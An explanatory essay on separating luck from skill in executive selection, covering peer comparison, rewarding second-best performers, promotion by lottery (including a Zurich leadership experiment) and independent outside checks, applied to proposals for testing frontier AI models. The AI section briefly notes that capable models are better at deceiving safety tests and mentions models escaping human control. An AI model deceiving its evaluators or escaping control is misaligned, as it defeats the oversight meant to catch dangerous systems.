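Subtracting the industry's gain from a company's gain can still leave luck in the result. Suppose an industry gains 10 per cent in a year and one company in it gains 20. If the company has borrowed so much that its value normally moves twice as far as the industry's, the industry's rise explains the whole gain, including the 10 points that the subtraction would credit to the chief executive. If the industry had fallen 10 per cent, the company would have lost 20 per cent.

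A board can also ask how many people made the same bet and failed. Suppose a founder who turned $10 million into $100 million was one of 100 who made the same bet. If five succeeded, the group put in $1 billion and got back $500 million, so it was a bad bet and this founder was lucky. If twenty succeeded, the group doubled its money, so it was a good bet, although the founder still needed some luck to win it.

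An investor can count the failures by listing every founder who applied for money, including those it turned down, and checking years later what became of them. Deciding which founders made the same bet is harder. Few companies made the same bet as OpenAI if that bet was to scale up language models before 2020, but thousands did if it was to start a risky technology company.

Peer comparison can also encourage gambling. If a company promotes the manager who beats the others by the most, it favours high-variance strategies.

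### Passing over the best result

Extreme results can be less reliable evidence of skill than fairly good ones, so Denrell and Liu suggested that it may be better to reward or copy the second-best performers. Similarly, Warwick Business School reports that Liu advises business schools to spend less time on stars and more on how people can get "from incompetent to okay".

The suggestion works well in the company with 90 cautious managers and ten bold ones, where both groups had the same average result. Nearly all the results above 3 come from bold managers, but only about 9 per cent of results between 1 and 2 do. A board that chose from the lower range would mostly avoid bold managers, and it would lose nothing because all the managers are equally good.

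In real companies, a board would need to know where results stop being a reliable guide, and that point differs between fields. *A normative theory of luck* compared academic papers' citation counts with the votes they received for impact in an exploratory survey. Among moderately highly cited papers, more citations could go with fewer votes, especially in management. This dip was in the middle of the range, not the top, so a rule of ignoring the most cited papers would have excluded the wrong papers. Liu needed thousands of music acts to find the best range in the charts, and no board has that many candidates.

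An extreme result can also come entirely from ability. Sornette and colleagues describe the physicist William Shockley's explanation of why some researchers were up to a hundred times as productive as others. If a task requires ten abilities whose effects multiply, someone 50 per cent better at each will produce about 58 times as much (1.5¹⁰). A company that discounts every extreme result will pass over such people.

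### Drawing lots among the qualified

A board that cannot tell its best candidates apart could set a threshold and choose at random among those who pass it. Liu and De Rond argue that top executives differ so little in skill that a random choice from a qualified pool should do about as well as picking the highest performer. According to Warwick Business School, Liu adds that the company could put the savings into research.

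A lottery would also reduce risk-takers' advantage. If the company with ten bold managers promotes whoever has the best result, a bold manager gets the job about 89 per cent of the time. If it draws lots among everyone with a result above 1, the chance falls to about 20 per cent. The threshold has to be low, though, because a lottery among those with results above 3 would still usually pick a bold manager.

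From 1718 the University of Basel chose professors by drawing lots among up to three finalists, because powerful families had been interfering with appointments. In *How to prevent leadership hubris?* (2020), Berger, Osterloh and colleagues tested a version of this procedure on 864 students in Zurich to see whether leaders chosen partly by chance would be less likely to abuse their position.

The students worked in 144 groups of six and took a quiz of 30 general-knowledge questions. In a third of the groups, the student with the highest score became leader. In another third, the experimenters drew lots among the top three, and in the rest they drew lots among all six. The leader then chose one of four ways to divide real money:

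| Option | Leader gets | Each of the other five gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 210 | 210 |
| Default | 220 | 190 |
| Selfish | 270 | 130 |
| Very selfish | 370 | 10 |

Each unit was worth about 11 cents. Compared with the default, the very selfish option gave the leader 150 more units and cost the others a total of 900 units.

Berger and colleagues predicted that the lottery would restrain overconfident leaders, defined as those who overestimated their own quiz score, and it seemed to do so. The next table shows how many leaders took either of the selfish options. The paper gives the figures for overconfident leaders, and the rest follow from its statistical estimates.

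| How the group got its leader | Overconfident leaders | Other leaders | All leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 11 of 28 | 4 of 20 | 15 of 48 |
| Lot among the top three | 3 of 25 | 10 of 23 | 13 of 48 |
| Lot among all six | 6 of 17 | 8 of 31 | 14 of 48 |

The overconfident leaders who had won outright took more than others thought they deserved. In a follow-up experiment, 168 people judged what division would be fair, and only 7 per cent of those asked about leaders with the highest score favoured a selfish option.

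But the leaders who were not overconfident behaved worse when the experimenters drew lots among the top three, and this cancelled most of the benefit. Overall, 27 per cent of the leaders chosen by lot were selfish, compared with 31 per cent of those chosen for having the highest score, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Berger and colleagues regard the behaviour of the leaders who were not overconfident as outside their research question, but a company that adopted a lottery would get both kinds of leader.

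The lottery also produced less competent leaders. Leaders with the highest score had answered almost seven more questions correctly than their followers, while those drawn from the top three had answered only about 3.5 more. The experiment measured greed in a single decision by students, so it cannot show whether a lottery would make a chief executive more careful with risk.

Liu recognises that employees may lose confidence in a leader chosen at random, which could hurt the company, so he suggests making the draw in secret. A secret draw would still stop the board from favouring gamblers. But Berger and colleagues expect a lottery to make leaders humbler because they know that luck chose them, and that benefit would be lost if the new chief executive didn't know about the draw.

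### Relying less on the leader

If other people check decisions that could cause a disaster, it matters less whether the leader rose through skill or luck. The safety standards that made anaesthesia much less deadly in the 1980s worked this way and did not require finding more cautious anaesthetists.

Amodei's proposals of November 2026 would do something similar for frontier AI companies. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees, and the government could block a release or a training run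 that posed an unacceptable risk.

Suppose a leader fails to notice 30 per cent of dangerous models, and so does an outside evaluator. If their mistakes are independent, only 9 per cent of dangerous models will get past both. If the evaluator relies on the company's own tests and makes the same mistakes, 30 per cent will still get through. Adding an evaluator also means rejecting more safe models. If each independently rejects 10 per cent of them, the company loses 19 per cent instead of 10.

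The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, asks why the government would judge safety any better than the people who build AI. It notes Amodei's own warning that more intelligent models are better at deceiving tests. This is a serious problem for any evaluator, and such a model could fool the company and the government in the same way. But an outside evaluator can be useful without being wiser than the company, as long as it makes some different mistakes and has nothing to gain from the model's release.

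Outside evaluators also need some power. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to Amodei's September plan because bank regulators work only when serious government penalties back them up. The November proposals partly address this objection by letting the government block models.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has a different objection. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote him calling the plan "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs and small companies cannot. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion, but 40 per cent at one that earns $50 million. The rules could then protect the winners of earlier gambles from new competitors and keep the same few leaders in place.

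Limiting the rules to frontier models would spare most small companies, but not a new company that wanted to build one. VandeHei and Allen note that smaller models can also be dangerous, especially if people can download and alter them. The government could pay for the testing, which would reduce large companies' advantage but not the delay.

Without a law, companies are likely to do less. Amodei suggests waiting 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model is allowed to help build its successor. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own. The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei calls very substantial given that rivals are rarely more than a few months behind.

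### What caution costs

All these methods can remove people whose bold bets were right. When a few huge successes pay for all the failures, as they do for start-up investors, screening out people with highly variable results can remove most of the gains. *A normative theory of luck* adds that even misplaced admiration for stars can be useful, because people copy them imperfectly and sometimes discover something new.

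Majority votes are especially likely to reject good ideas that most experts dislike. Suppose each expert has an independent 20 per cent chance of supporting such an idea. A panel of five that decides by majority will approve it only 6 per cent of the time. If one supporter is enough, the chance of approval rises to 67 per cent. Scaling was this kind of idea in 2018, and a laboratory that required a majority of the field to agree would probably not have tried it.

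The same arithmetic applies to a terrible idea that one expert in five supports. A majority vote would stop it 94 per cent of the time, while a rule that needs only one supporter would let it through 67 per cent of the time. An organisation can therefore let one supporter approve a cheap experiment but require wide agreement for anything irreversible. Under such rules, OpenAI's early work on language models could have gone ahead with a single supporter, but training a model that might escape human control would require wide agreement.
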